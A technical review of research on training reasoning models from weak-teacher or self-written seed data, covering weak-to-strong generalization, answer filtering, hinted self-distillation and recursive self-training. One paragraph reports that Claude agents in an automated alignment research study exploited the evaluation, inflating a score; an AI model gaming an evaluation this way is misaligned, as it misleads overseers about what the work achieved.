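Research on seed data from weaker models began with labels instead of reasoning traces. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used a weak model in place of people to study whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels without removing the wrong ones. *Weak-to-strong generalization* is the tendency of the larger model to outperform its supervisor.

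They measured it with the *performance gap recovered* (PGR), which Yuan and colleagues' formula closely follows:

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{strong model trained on weak labels}-\text{weak model}}{\text{strong model trained on correct labels}-\text{weak model}}$$

A PGR of 0 means the student does no better than its weak teacher, and a PGR of 1 means the teacher's labels worked as well as correct ones. If the teacher scores 60%, the student trained on its labels scores 70%, and the same model trained on correct labels scores 80%, the PGR is 0.5.

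When GPT-4 was trained on labels from a model at about the level of GPT-2, it typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two models on 22 language tasks. Results on chess puzzles were mixed. Stronger models trained on weaker models' labels usually recovered only about 10% of the gap when predicting which of two chatbot responses people would prefer.

Whether a student model copies its teacher's mistakes depends partly on how predictable those mistakes are. Suppose a teacher labels yes-or-no questions and is right 80% of the time. If its mistakes follow no pattern, a student that has learned the labels well gives the correct answer a probability of 80% on every question, so its most likely answer is always correct. If the teacher is instead wrong on every question that contains a negation, the student can learn to make the same mistakes, which would leave its accuracy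 at 80% too.

Burns and colleagues found that students agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, so the students must have copied some mistakes. Larger students copied fewer of them, even though they had more capacity to do so. Adding a loss term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions reduced the copying. With the weakest teacher and the largest student, this term raised the median performance gap recovered (PGR) on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

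Later researchers, including Yuan and colleagues, extended the approach to reasoning traces and found better training methods. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two people spent seven days on earlier methods with a 0.5B teacher and a 4B student, and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23 on a chat dataset. Claude agents reached 0.97 after five more days. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the improvement vanished in production. Anthropic also found that the agents exploited the evaluation in unexpected ways, so 0.97 is a poor guide to what weak supervision can usually achieve.

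### Limiting the errors that the student copies

Filtering can determine whether seed data from a weaker model helps or harms the student. For the 7B student and the 0.5B teacher, removing traces with wrong answers turned a loss of 8.2 points into a gain of 9.0, even though it left fewer examples to train on.

The wrong answers may not have caused the damage. When the same student trained only on the 1.5B teacher's wrong-answer traces, its average over five tests rose from 30.7% to 43.8%. Training on all of that teacher's traces raised it to 45.6%, and training on only the correct ones raised it to 50.8%. The 0.5B teacher's wrong-answer traces may have had worse flaws, such as incoherent reasoning, that the answer check also caught.

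The same check probably did less good on the medical questions, where a weak teacher can often pass it by guessing.

Developers can also limit copying by mixing the teacher's output with better data. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, tested this in pretraining. Their teachers did not write any text. They supplied probabilities for the next token in real documents, and the student learned from both the probabilities and the documents:

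$$\mathcal{L}=(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{teacher}}$$

The student learns a blend of the actual next token and the teacher's prediction, where $\alpha$ is the weight on the teacher's prediction. Suppose the teacher gives the actual next token a probability of only 10%. With $\alpha=0.2$, the student's target for that token is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 82%. With $\alpha=1$, the target is 10%, so the student learns the teacher's mistake in full.

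The main student had 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 50 billion tokens. One weaker teacher had 0.7 billion parameters and trained on 30 billion tokens. Mixing in its predictions at $\alpha=0.2$ improved the student's accuracy on 15 tests by an average of 1.3% relative to ordinary pretraining. Learning only from the teacher reduced accuracy by 4.5%.

The 1.3% gain amounts to about half a percentage point. It may be partly chance, because Lu and Liu chose the best of six values of $\alpha$ using the test results, and this student became slightly worse at predicting text. The evidence is stronger for a teacher with the same size and amount of training as the student, which improved the student's accuracy by 1.5% and its predictions on unfamiliar kinds of text by 3.5%. More training made an 8B teacher less helpful. As its training increased from 30 to 300 billion tokens, the student's accuracy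 gain fell from 4.3% to 2.8%.

A seed set usually has no real text to correct the teacher's tokens, so it is closer to the case where $\alpha=1$. The verifier corrects only the final answer.

Training longer on weak data gives the student more opportunity to learn the data's errors. When the gap between the models was large, Burns and colleagues' students often improved at first and then got worse before finishing one pass through the data. Stopping at the best point, identified using correct labels, raised PGR on the language tasks by 15 percentage points over training to the end. Burns and colleagues didn't count this as a valid method because their setup assumed that nobody had correct labels. In self-improvement, however, developers usually have problems with known answers and can use some of them to decide when to stop.

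Repeating training data sometimes helps. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that, for the same number of updates, many passes over a small set of long traces worked much better than fewer passes over a larger set. Yuan and colleagues also used several passes successfully. The best number of passes probably depends on how many errors the traces contain and how easily the student can learn them.

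### What the student already knows

Eliciting an ability works only if the student already has it. Burns and colleagues found that their largest models could do many of the language tasks about as well from five examples in a prompt as after fine-tuning. Those models evidently had most of the necessary ability already, which helps explain why poor labels were enough. On chess puzzles, by contrast, larger students recovered a smaller share of the gap from a given teacher. Training models of intermediate size first, with each one labeling data for the next, improved the results.

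This may be another reason for the difference between the medical and mathematics results. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had extra training in mathematics and was much larger than its weak teachers. The medical student model was only twice its teacher's size. No reasoning style can help a model recall a drug's side effects if it never learned them.

A student model may also know the subject but not have learned to reason through a problem. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) studied a different kind of weak supervision, in which RL used few training problems, unreliable rewards, or majority votes in place of known answers. Llama-3.2-3B learned substantially under these conditions only if it had first been trained on explicit reasoning traces. Another version received 52 billion tokens of extra pretraining but was then trained on answers without the reasoning, and it failed to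 generalize when problems were scarce or rewards came from majority votes. For this model, the form of the seed examples affected how much it improved during RL as well as how well it performed beforehand.

The student also benefits more if its teacher fails on different problems. Suppose each model solves 70% of a problem set. If they fail on the same problems, the teacher's correct traces cover only problems the student can already solve. If their failures are independent, the teacher solves 70% of the problems the student misses, which is 21% of the full set.

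*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a student outperforms its weaker teacher by at least the amount they disagree, so a student that copies its teacher perfectly gains no advantage. The paper also warns against training the student for too long.

This source of improvement may be shrinking. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) distinguishes between eliciting the student's existing knowledge and adding knowledge that only the teacher has, and reports that models' mistakes are becoming more similar as the models improve. Overlapping mistakes may have weakened Zhong and colleagues' seed, since both models belonged to the Qwen2.5 family. But Yuan and colleagues' models all belonged to that family too, so a shared origin alone doesn't make a weak seed fail.

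### Equal numbers and equal cost

A fair comparison of teachers depends on which resource is limited. If the number of examples is limited, each teacher should supply the same number. If computing power is limited, a teacher that needs less of it per attempt should get more attempts.

Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better*, worked out the exchange rate. A model with $P$ parameters needs about $2P$ arithmetic operations to write one token. If both models write solutions of the same length, equal computing power allows

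$$S_{\text{weak}}=\frac{P_{\text{strong}}}{P_{\text{weak}}}\,S_{\text{strong}}$$

where $S$ is the number of solutions per problem. They compared Gemma2-9B with Gemma2-27B, so the smaller model could write three solutions for each one from the larger.

Suppose the strong teacher solves each problem on 50% of its tries and the weak one on 30%. Suppose also that the reasoning is faulty in 10% of the strong teacher's correct answers and 20% of the weak teacher's. The table shows the expected results for 100 problems.

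| Teacher and tries per problem | Problems solved at least once | Traces with correct answers | With faulty reasoning | With sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, 1 try | 50 | 50 | 5 | 45 |
| Weak, 1 try | 30 | 30 | 6 | 24 |
| Weak, 3 tries | 66 | 90 | 18 | 72 |

With the same number of tries, the strong teacher does better on every measure. With the same budget, the weak teacher solves more problems and produces more sound traces, but also over three times as many faulty ones. The weak teacher can match the strong teacher's 50 solved problems if it gets three tries at each problem and has a success rate of only about 21% per try, because $1-(1-0.21)^3$ is about 0.5.

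The advantage of getting more tries from a weak teacher depends on it having some chance of success on most problems. If it always solves the same 30 problems and never solves the rest, three tries at each still cover only 30. The advantage also shrinks if the weak teacher writes longer traces, since doubling their length cuts the number of tries from three to 1.5 for the same computing power.

The Gemma models followed the pattern in the table. When the larger model generated one solution per problem and the smaller generated three, the smaller model solved 11% more of the MATH training problems and produced 86% more distinct correct solutions per problem. Its correct answers also came from faulty reasoning 7% more often, according to human ratings of 50 solutions from each model.

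Gemma2-27B nevertheless scored 5.8% higher on MATH, in relative terms, after training on the smaller model's solutions than after training on its own. The advantage was still 4.3% when Bansal and colleagues used ten times as many samples. When Gemma2-27B was trained on the smaller model's solutions, its answers also contained no more faulty reasoning than when it was trained on its own.

The ranking reversed when each teacher generated one solution per problem. The larger Gemma model's data was also slightly better when Bansal and colleagues skipped the answer check, which left over 65% of the answers in each set wrong. The weaker teacher's advantage depended on both generating many solutions with little compute and discarding those with wrong answers.

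Prices can favour the weaker model even more. In August 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro cost 35 times as much per output token as Gemini 1.5 Flash. For the same money, Flash solved 81% of the problems at least once and Pro solved 61%. Gemma-7B's accuracy was 31.6% higher in relative terms when it was trained on Flash's data instead of Pro's. Flash's data was still better without an answer check. However, for two of the three students, five unchecked solutions per problem worked better than 35, probably because they contained fewer wrong answers.

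A less capable teacher can sometimes produce better students even when every teacher supplies the same number of examples. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) gave several teachers the same tasks and kept 8,100 successful trajectories from each. DeepSeek-V3.2 solved the fewest tasks, yet it produced the best 8B and 32B students. It remained the best teacher when trajectories with error messages were removed, so examples of recovering from errors don't explain its lead. DeepSeek-V3.2 was weak only relative to the other teachers, so this result is further evidence that the strongest teacher isn't always best, but weaker evidence about teachers less capable than the student.

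Zhong and colleagues compared medical seeds with equal numbers of traces. With equal compute, the 1.5B teacher could have written about 21 traces for each one from QwQ-32B. Its seed would probably still have been poor, because many of the extra correct answers would have been lucky guesses.

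## Seed data from the model itself

On average, a model learns nothing from training on its own unfiltered writing. Self-written seed data changes the model only through the developer's interventions, such as removing wrong answers, putting a hint in the prompt or changing how the model picks its words. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a reasoning model on 800 of its own correct traces, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell only from 54.8% to 51.0%. When they instead used 800 correct traces that the model had written while it could see a solution, its accuracy fell to 20.2%.

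### Why unfiltered samples carry no signal

SFT on an output $y$ moves the parameters in the direction $\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y)$. For text that the model wrote itself, this direction averages to zero, which helped to explain Rath and colleagues' results. The derivation takes one line:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y)\right]=\sum_y p_\theta(y)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta p_\theta(y)}{p_\theta(y)}=\nabla_\theta\sum_y p_\theta(y)=\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

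The last step works because the probabilities of all possible outputs add up to 1 for any parameters. *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the same derivation for a single token.

Suppose a model answers a problem correctly with probability 0.3 and incorrectly with probability 0.7. Training on a correct sample raises the correct answer's raw score by 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, and training on an incorrect sample lowers it by 0.3. Correct samples are rarer but change the score more, so the average change is 0.3 × 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.

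The number of correct answers in a set of samples varies by chance. If a model is right 30% of the time, a set of ten samples contains three correct answers on average, but about one set in ten contains five and about one in eight contains only one. A model that fitted such a set perfectly would go from 30% accuracy to 50% in the first case and 10% in the second.

Seed sets often have only one trace per problem. Suppose a model solves each problem in a set 30% of the time, and is then trained on one unfiltered sample of its own per problem. If it fitted those samples perfectly, it would always solve about 30% of the problems and never solve the rest. Its average accuracy on the set would stay the same, but its pass@10 would drop from 97% to about 30%.

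### What filtering and hints add

If a verifier removes the wrong answers, the samples no longer cancel out. Let $P$ be the pass rate, the total probability of all correct outputs. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that the average direction over correct samples is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y)\mid y\text{ correct}\right]=\frac{\nabla_\theta P}{P}$$

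The numerator is the policy gradient, the direction in which the simplest form of RL moves the model to raise its pass rate. In the example, the gradient for the correct answer's score is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Dividing by 0.3 gives 0.7, the push from a correct sample.

Dividing by the pass rate $P$ gives hard problems more weight. If the developer samples until each problem has one correct trace, a problem with a 5% pass rate gets 16 times the weight of one with an 80% pass rate. With a fixed number of attempts $N$, the weight cannot exceed $N$. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that averaging over the successful attempts multiplies the policy gradient by pass@$N$ divided by $P$. For a 1% pass rate and ten attempts, this factor is about 10 instead of $1/P = 100$. If the developer keeps every correct attempt and weights them all equally, the extra weight disappears because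 hard problems contribute fewer traces.

This equivalence with RL holds only for the first update. The model then changes while the seed data stays the same, so further training pulls it towards a fixed target, the original model's distribution with the wrong answers removed. That target contains only solutions the original model could already write, in their original relative proportions.

A hint $h$ changes the distribution that the samples come from. The model writes $y$ with the hint in its prompt, then trains on $y$ without it. At the start of training, the average direction is

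$$\sum_y\left[p_\theta(y\mid h)-p_\theta(y)\right]\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y)$$

Training therefore reinforces everything the hint made more common, whether or not it is related to correctness. If the hint raises the model's accuracy in the example to 98%, the three kinds of data compare as follows.

| Seed data | Correct answers in the data | Average push on the correct answer's score |
|---|---|---|
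| Samples without a hint, all kept | 30% | 0 |
| Samples without a hint, wrong answers removed | 100% | +0.70 |
| Samples with a hint, all kept | 98% | +0.68 |

The hint and the filter give almost the same result if only the answers count, but they can leave different reasoning in the seed data. Suppose the model can reach the correct answer by a long trace that includes checking or by a short one that doesn't. Without the hint, it writes the long correct trace 27% of the time and the short one 3% of the time. With the hint, it writes them 5% and 93% of the time. After the verifier removes the wrong answers, 90% of the unhinted traces include checking, compared with 5% of the hinted ones. Training on the hinted traces therefore teaches the model to skip checking, even though every answer in them is correct.

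### Traces written with the solution in view

Kim and colleagues found this kind of shift in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. They chose 100 mathematics problems that the model had solved in one to four of eight attempts, then had it solve them again with different amounts of help. To measure expressed doubt, they counted how often it used ten words, including "wait", "hmm", "maybe" and "check".

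| Help in the prompt | Accuracy (%) | Average length (tokens) | Doubt words per response | Doubt words per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| Correct solution without its thinking | 78 | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| A response written with the full solution in view | 95 | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| Full correct solution, thinking included | 98 | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

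When the prompt included the full solution, the model wrote one-seventh as much, and expressions of doubt were roughly one-third as frequent per token. Its token predictions were also more certain, with average entropy falling from 0.385 to 0.218. With the answer already provided, there was little reason to explore or double-check.

For the fine-tuning test, Kim and colleagues built two sets of 800 correct traces, one written with the full solution in view (hinted) and one without it (unhinted). The hinted traces averaged about 2,000 tokens and the unhinted ones about 12,000. The table shows accuracy in percent on four mathematics tests.

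| Fine-tuning data | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.79 | 37.92 | 89.06 | 92.19 |
| Unhinted traces | 51.04 | 40.00 | 87.66 | 90.93 |
| Hinted traces | 20.21 | 12.71 | 57.03 | 65.52 |

The small changes after training on unhinted traces could be due to chance. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, note that AIME scores can differ by up to 15 points between two random seeds. The losses after training on hinted traces are much too large and consistent to be due to chance, particularly the 27-point drop on the 500 questions of MATH500.

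Kim and colleagues argue that this happens because the hinted traces rely on information the model won't have at test time. In their account, a model that imitates them sticks with its first idea and doesn't learn to check whether it is wrong. To test whether losing the expressions of doubt was itself a cause, they trained the same model with GRPO and penalised the ten words directly, capping the advantage at −0.5 wherever one appeared, even in a correct attempt. Responses became shorter and accuracy fell, though by less than in their runs of on-policy self-distillation. In that method, a copy of the model with the solution in its prompt supplies token probabilities for the student's own attempts.

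This is good evidence that suppressing doubt contributes to the damage, but it doesn't separate the effect of the words that express doubt from the effect of the checking that follows them. When Li and colleagues deleted phrases such as "wait" from a teacher's traces and left the steps in place, the student lost only about 3 points, so the checking probably matters more than the words that introduce it. The fine-tuning test also lacks a useful control, a set of equally short correct traces that the model wrote without a hint. Kim and colleagues didn't run RL on the damaged model, so it's unknown how much of the lost accuracy later training would restore.

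Prompting the model to express more doubt helped only slightly. Kim and colleagues told it to solve the problem from scratch, skip no steps and include as much uncertainty as possible. With the solution still in view, its traces grew from 1,873 to 3,098 tokens, and the number of doubt words rose from 8.8 to 31.4, far below the 182.5 it used without seeing the solution. When they used this prompt in on-policy self-distillation, most of the loss in accuracy remained. Removing the thinking from the solution reduced the loss more, but the model still ended below its starting accuracy.

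Seeing the solution may also help a capable model less than one would expect. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) had models choose how to continue from about 150 points where an attempt had gone wrong, with or without the solution in view. Seeing the solution raised the success rate from 57.4% to 63.1% for a 1.7B model, but only from 73.7% to 74.3% for a 4B model, and the rate for an 8B model fell from 80.5% to 79.3%. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) concludes that extra context can widen the gap between the hinted and unhinted model without making the training more useful.

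Hints did help in STaR, where GPT-J could hardly add two-digit numbers without them. GPT-J had few correct traces to learn from, and it did not already produce long, self-correcting reasoning that training could weaken.

### Where hinted self-distillation helped

Earlier work had found that on-policy self-distillation made models more accurate and more concise than GRPO did in programming, tool use, chemistry and some other sciences. Kim and colleagues think this is because the test problems closely resembled the training problems. The chemistry set had 2,400 questions of only six types, with a tenth held back for testing. The programming set had 131 problems, all used for both training and testing. Kim and colleagues' own mathematics set had 14,000 varied problems, and they tested on separate competitions.

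They checked this by training Qwen3-8B on 1 to 512 of the mathematics problems. With 128 or fewer, self-distillation quickly reached high training scores while making responses up to eight times shorter. With 512, it began to fall behind GRPO. On AIME 2024 and MATH500, the trained model did worse than the original, and the drop was larger when it had trained on fewer problems. A model apparently doesn't need expressions of doubt to solve familiar problems, so testing it on those won't reveal that it has lost them.

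### Recursive training on unfiltered text

*Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* (Nakamura, Kiyomaru et al., 2026) tested what happens when a model trains repeatedly on its own plain text. The experiments used the 7B and 13B OLMo-2 models, whose pretraining data is public. In each round, the current model wrote a billion tokens and then trained on them in the same way as in pretraining. It started each text from nothing or from the first 3 or 64 tokens of a real document. The table gives average scores on six tests of knowledge and reading.

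| Model and opening text | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, none | 59.9 | 59.5 | 58.9 | 58.6 |
| 7B, 3 tokens | 59.9 | 59.2 | 58.7 | 58.4 |
| 7B, 64 tokens | 59.9 | 59.8 | 59.5 | 59.0 |
| 13B, none | 65.3 | 64.5 | 64.2 | 63.6 |
| 13B, 3 tokens | 65.3 | 64.6 | 64.0 | 63.1 |
| 13B, 64 tokens | 65.3 | 64.0 | 63.9 | 63.6 |

All six runs declined in every round, which fits the derivation. On average, a round does not push the model towards anything better, but it adds sampling error that the next round inherits, with no outside data to correct it. When GPT-4o compared real pretraining text with text the 7B model wrote starting from nothing, it preferred the real text 86% of the time in the first round and 98% in the third.

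Selecting samples by how predictable they were to the model didn't help. After one round, the 7B model scored 59.8 with the most predictable third, 59.9 with the middle third and 59.5 with the least predictable. Predictability is a poor substitute for checking correctness, since a model can assign high probability to its own mistakes.

Nakamura and colleagues call the decline model collapse, which seems a strong term for a loss of one or two points over three billion tokens. In their control with real text, a billion tokens from OLMo-2's second-stage training data raised the 7B model's score to 60.6 but left the 13B model's at 65.3. The larger model therefore scored only 0.8 points lower when trained on its own text than on real text.

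### Changing how the model picks its words

Unfiltered samples can carry a signal if the model writes them under altered sampling settings. Temperature $T$ makes the choice of tokens more random when it is above 1 and less random when it is below 1. Truncation restricts the choice to a set $S$ of the most likely tokens. Together they change the probability of a token $v$ in $S$ from $p(v)$ to

$$q(v)=\frac{p(v)^{1/T}}{\sum_{u\in S}p(u)^{1/T}}$$

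and rule out every token outside $S$. The push on a token's score is then $q(v)-p(v)$, which is zero everywhere only if the settings leave the probabilities unchanged.

This push does not depend on which answers are correct. In the two-answer example, where the wrong answer is more common, a temperature of 0.5 would lower the share of correct answers from 30% to 16%, and always taking the most likely answer would lower it to zero. A temperature of 2 would raise it to 40%.

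Zhang and colleagues nevertheless found large gains in programming. They gave six models about 10,000 competition problems, sampled one solution per problem from each, and removed only empty responses and single-line stubs. They then fine-tuned each model on its own solutions without running the code. The table gives results in percent on LiveCodeBench v6.

| Model | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@5 before | Pass@5 after |
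|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12.7 | 16.2 | 23.0 | 24.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 34.0 | 41.5 | 41.0 | 56.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 42.4 | 55.3 | 53.5 | 71.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 54.5 | 57.8 | 67.5 | 71.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 66.1 | 68.2 | 76.7 | 80.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 69.1 | 74.4 | 86.1 | 88.0 |

(The pass@1 gain for GPT-OSS-20B is probably overstated. Zhang and colleagues report changes of +3.3, −0.8 and +1.7 points on easy, medium and hard problems, which can't average to +5.3.)

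The paper explains the gains by distinguishing two kinds of position in a program. At a "lock", only one token is right, though the model still gives many wrong ones a little probability. At a "fork", such as the choice between a loop and a recursive call, several tokens could lead to a good solution. A high temperature helps the model explore at forks but causes errors at locks. Training on truncated samples removes most of the unlikely tokens at locks and leaves several options open at forks, so the model can use a higher temperature with less risk of error. This would explain why pass@5 rose more than pass@1 in all four Qwen models.

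Adjusting the temperature without training helped much less. Across the settings Zhang and colleagues tried, the original Qwen3-30B-Instruct scored between 41.3% and 43.5%, and its best score was almost 12 points below the fine-tuned version's.

They also ran an extreme test, sampling from this model at a temperature of 2 without truncation. About 62% of the outputs contained no usable code, and many turned into gibberish in several languages. Training on them still raised pass@1 to 48.1% and pass@5 to 64.0%. These are the best results from many checkpoints and settings, so they somewhat overstate the gain, but the model clearly wasn't learning from correct programs.

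### Whether the text has to be the model's own

Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, compared training Qwen2.5-0.5B on its own text with training it on text from other models. They sampled about five million tokens from each source without a prompt, and trained on each set for 40 passes at a very low learning rate. The model's own text helped most with reasoning, mathematics and code. Text from Qwen2.5-7B came next, followed by text from Qwen3-8B, even though Qwen3-8B is more capable. Text from LLaMA-3.2-1B helped least and often made the model worse.

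Qwen text did no more for LLaMA-3.2-1B than that model's own text did, so it isn't better for every model. LLaMA-3.2-1B gained only on multiple-choice tests of comprehension and knowledge, and its programming got worse. Alemohammad and colleagues conclude that this kind of training strengthens abilities a model already has, and that a source helps only if it suits the student. They didn't measure what makes a source suitable, and the full ranking comes from one small student.

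Most of these comparisons used a temperature of 1.25, where the derivation allows a signal. The smaller gains at a temperature of 1 are harder to explain, but they may come from the 40 passes over a fixed sample or from the exclusion of texts under 50 tokens. Nakamura and colleagues found no such gains with much larger models and a learning rate at least 60 times as high.

The average surprisal of the text did not predict whether it would help. At a temperature of 1.25, the Qwen2.5-0.5B student's own text and LLaMA-3.2-1B's text had almost the same surprisal for the student (9.10 and 9.01), but only its own text improved its reasoning. A surprisal of 9 means a typical token probability of about one in 8,000, so much of this text must have been close to gibberish. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether surprisal is useful for choosing among ordinary reasoning traces.

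### Writing both the questions and the answers

A model can also write its own problems, but these have no known answers to check against. In *The Self-Improvement Paradox*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a vote instead of a verifier. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote 75,000 math word problems and rewrote any that were too similar to earlier ones. It then answered each problem five times, and Sun and colleagues kept one of the most common answers with its reasoning.

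Voting amplifies whatever the model already tends to answer. Suppose a model answers a problem five times and always makes the same mistake when it is wrong. If it is right 70% of the time, the majority answer is right 84% of the time, but if it is right only 30% of the time, the majority answer is right 16% of the time. Voting therefore helps on problems the model usually solves and hurts on those it usually gets wrong.

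Fine-tuning raised the model's GSM8K accuracy from 34.5% to 63.3% when the prompt contained no examples, but only from 75.8% to 77.6% when it contained five. Because the original model already scored well above 63.3% with examples in the prompt, most of the gain without them probably came from drawing out an existing ability. Sun and colleagues instead attribute 86% of the newly solved problems to better reasoning, based on GPT-4o's classification of the earlier errors. Scores on five tests outside mathematics changed by less than two points.

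Without these precautions, the self-written data reduced accuracy. With five examples in the prompt, accuracy fell to 73.0% without the vote, 71.1% without rewriting similar problems, and 70.6% without either.

### Self-written preference pairs before RL

Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Metis-SPECS*, used self-written data only to teach a format, and left the reasoning to later RL. They started with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an image-and-text model, and built 9,000 pairs of responses in which both answers were correct but only the preferred response followed the required format. They often broke the other response's format themselves, for instance by deleting the tags around the reasoning. They then trained the model with DPO plus an SFT loss on the preferred response, and finished with GRPO.

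They also varied who wrote the preferred responses. The table gives average scores on five tests of reasoning about images. The original model scored 43.31.

| Writer of the preferred responses | After the seed step | After RL | Gain from RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 42.89 | 46.43 | +3.54 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 44.90 | 48.98 | +4.08 |
| Original model | 45.07 | 48.79 | +3.72 |
| Original model after a brief run of RL | 47.27 | 50.02 | +2.75 |

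Chen and colleagues count the last row as self-distillation and conclude that it beats distillation from larger teachers. That row has the best scores before and after RL but the smallest gain from RL. However, its responses came from a version of the original model that had already been through a brief run of RL and averaged about 47.9 on the same tests, so the student was learning from a stronger model. Gemini 2.5 Flash had also removed responses whose reasoning didn't match the answer.

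The row for the original model is a fairer test of self-written data. Training on that model's data worked about as well as training on data from a teacher ten times its size, both before and after RL, so using a larger teacher made little difference for teaching a format.

The training method also mattered. Using SFT instead of DPO in the seed step lowered the final average from 50.02 to 47.65, which is no better than the original model after its brief run of RL without a seed step.

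### When to use self-written seeds

Correct traces that the model wrote without a hint are the safest kind of self-generated seed data, if the model can solve enough of the problems to supply them. They resemble what the model already writes, so they are unlikely to do much damage, but they may also do little to prepare it for self-improvement. In Zhong and colleagues' medical experiment, for example, the model improved little after training on its self-distilled seed. Such a seed makes most sense when the model can solve the problems but does not yet write its answers in the format the verifier requires.

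Samples drawn from a model with no filter, no hint and ordinary sampling settings are not worth training on. Altered sampling settings can make unfiltered samples useful, but the strong evidence for this comes from one team's work on programming. In other subjects, a developer would need to test whether the model's less likely tokens are mostly mistakes, as they seem to be in code.

Hinted traces take much less computing power to generate. On Kim and colleagues' 100 problems, the model wrote about 43,500 tokens for each correct trace without help, but only about 1,900 when shown the full solution. That reduction may justify the risk for a model that can barely solve the task. For a model that already reasons at length, more unhinted attempts are a better use of computing power, and a large drop in trace length after adding a hint is a reason to test the seeded model on unfamiliar problems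 before going further.

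## How repeated rounds carry the seed forward

In filtered self-training, the seeded model generates most of the data for the next round, so a weak seed can affect training long after the seed examples have become a small part of the mixture. A model that rarely solves hard problems supplies few traces for them, and checking final answers does not remove bad habits from those it does supply. Most of the gain usually comes in the first few rounds. Habits from the seed tend to persist or fade under SFT, but some kinds of preference training can strengthen them.

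### Which problems enter the data

A problem enters the next training set if at least one of the model's $K$ tries succeeds. For a pass rate of $p$, this happens with probability $1-(1-p)^K$, or pass@$K$, and the problem supplies $Kp$ traces on average. With ten tries, this gives the following:

| Pass rate | Chance of entering the data | Average number of traces |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 0.2 |
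| 10% | 65% | 1 |
| 50% | 99.9% | 5 |

A problem with a 50% pass rate supplies on average 25 times as many traces as one with a 2% pass rate, which usually supplies none.

A weaker seed tends to worsen this imbalance, because a small loss of ability compounds over a long solution. Suppose one seeded model gets each step right 95% of the time and another 90%. A solution is correct only if every step is. The table compares the two models on a problem set with equal numbers of 2-step, 10-step and 40-step problems, again with ten tries each.

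| Steps | Pass rate, 95% model | Enters the data | Share of traces | Pass rate, 90% model | Enters the data | Share of traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 100% | 55% | 81% | 100% | 69% |
| 10 | 60% | 100% | 37% | 35% | 99% | 30% |
| 40 | 13% | 75% | 8% | 1.5% | 14% | 1% |

Average accuracy is 54% for the first model and 39% for the second. The gap is proportionally much larger in the number of traces for the longest problems, where the second model supplies only about a ninth as many as the first.

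Capping the number of traces per problem, as ReST-EM does, reduces the excess of traces from easy problems, but it can't add traces for problems the model never solved. With one trace per solved problem, the 40-step problems would make up 27% of the first model's data but only 7% of the second's. More tries would help, but to have a 95% chance of solving a given 40-step problem at least once, the first model needs 22 tries and the second about 200.

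Later rounds can add long problems that the weaker model missed at first, if practice on short problems also improves its accuracy on long ones. If one round raised its accuracy per step from 90% to 95%, the chance that a 40-step problem enters the data would rise from 14% to 75%. Without that improvement, the model keeps training on problems it can already solve. Zhong and colleagues gave this explanation for the eventual decline of STaR and ReST-EM over five rounds.

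A weaker start can also leave more room for improvement. *Progress or Regress?* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2024) fine-tuned several models on the same labelled problems and then ran repeated rounds. On GSM8K, LLaMA-2-7B gained 12.3 points from filtered self-training and peaked at 53.9%, while LLaMA-3-8B gained less but peaked at 69.1%. Gains generally levelled off or began to reverse after four or five iterations. Because the original models differed, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a seed.

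### What a correctness filter leaves in

A correctness filter selects for one property only. Suppose a habit appears in a share $s$ of a model's attempts, and that attempts with the habit pass the filter at rate $a$ while the others pass at rate $b$. Among the accepted traces, the share is

$$s'=\frac{sa}{sa+(1-s)b}$$

If $a=b$, then $s'=s$ and the filter doesn't affect the habit. This would apply to a habit of using bullet points or a political opinion that never comes up in the algebra.

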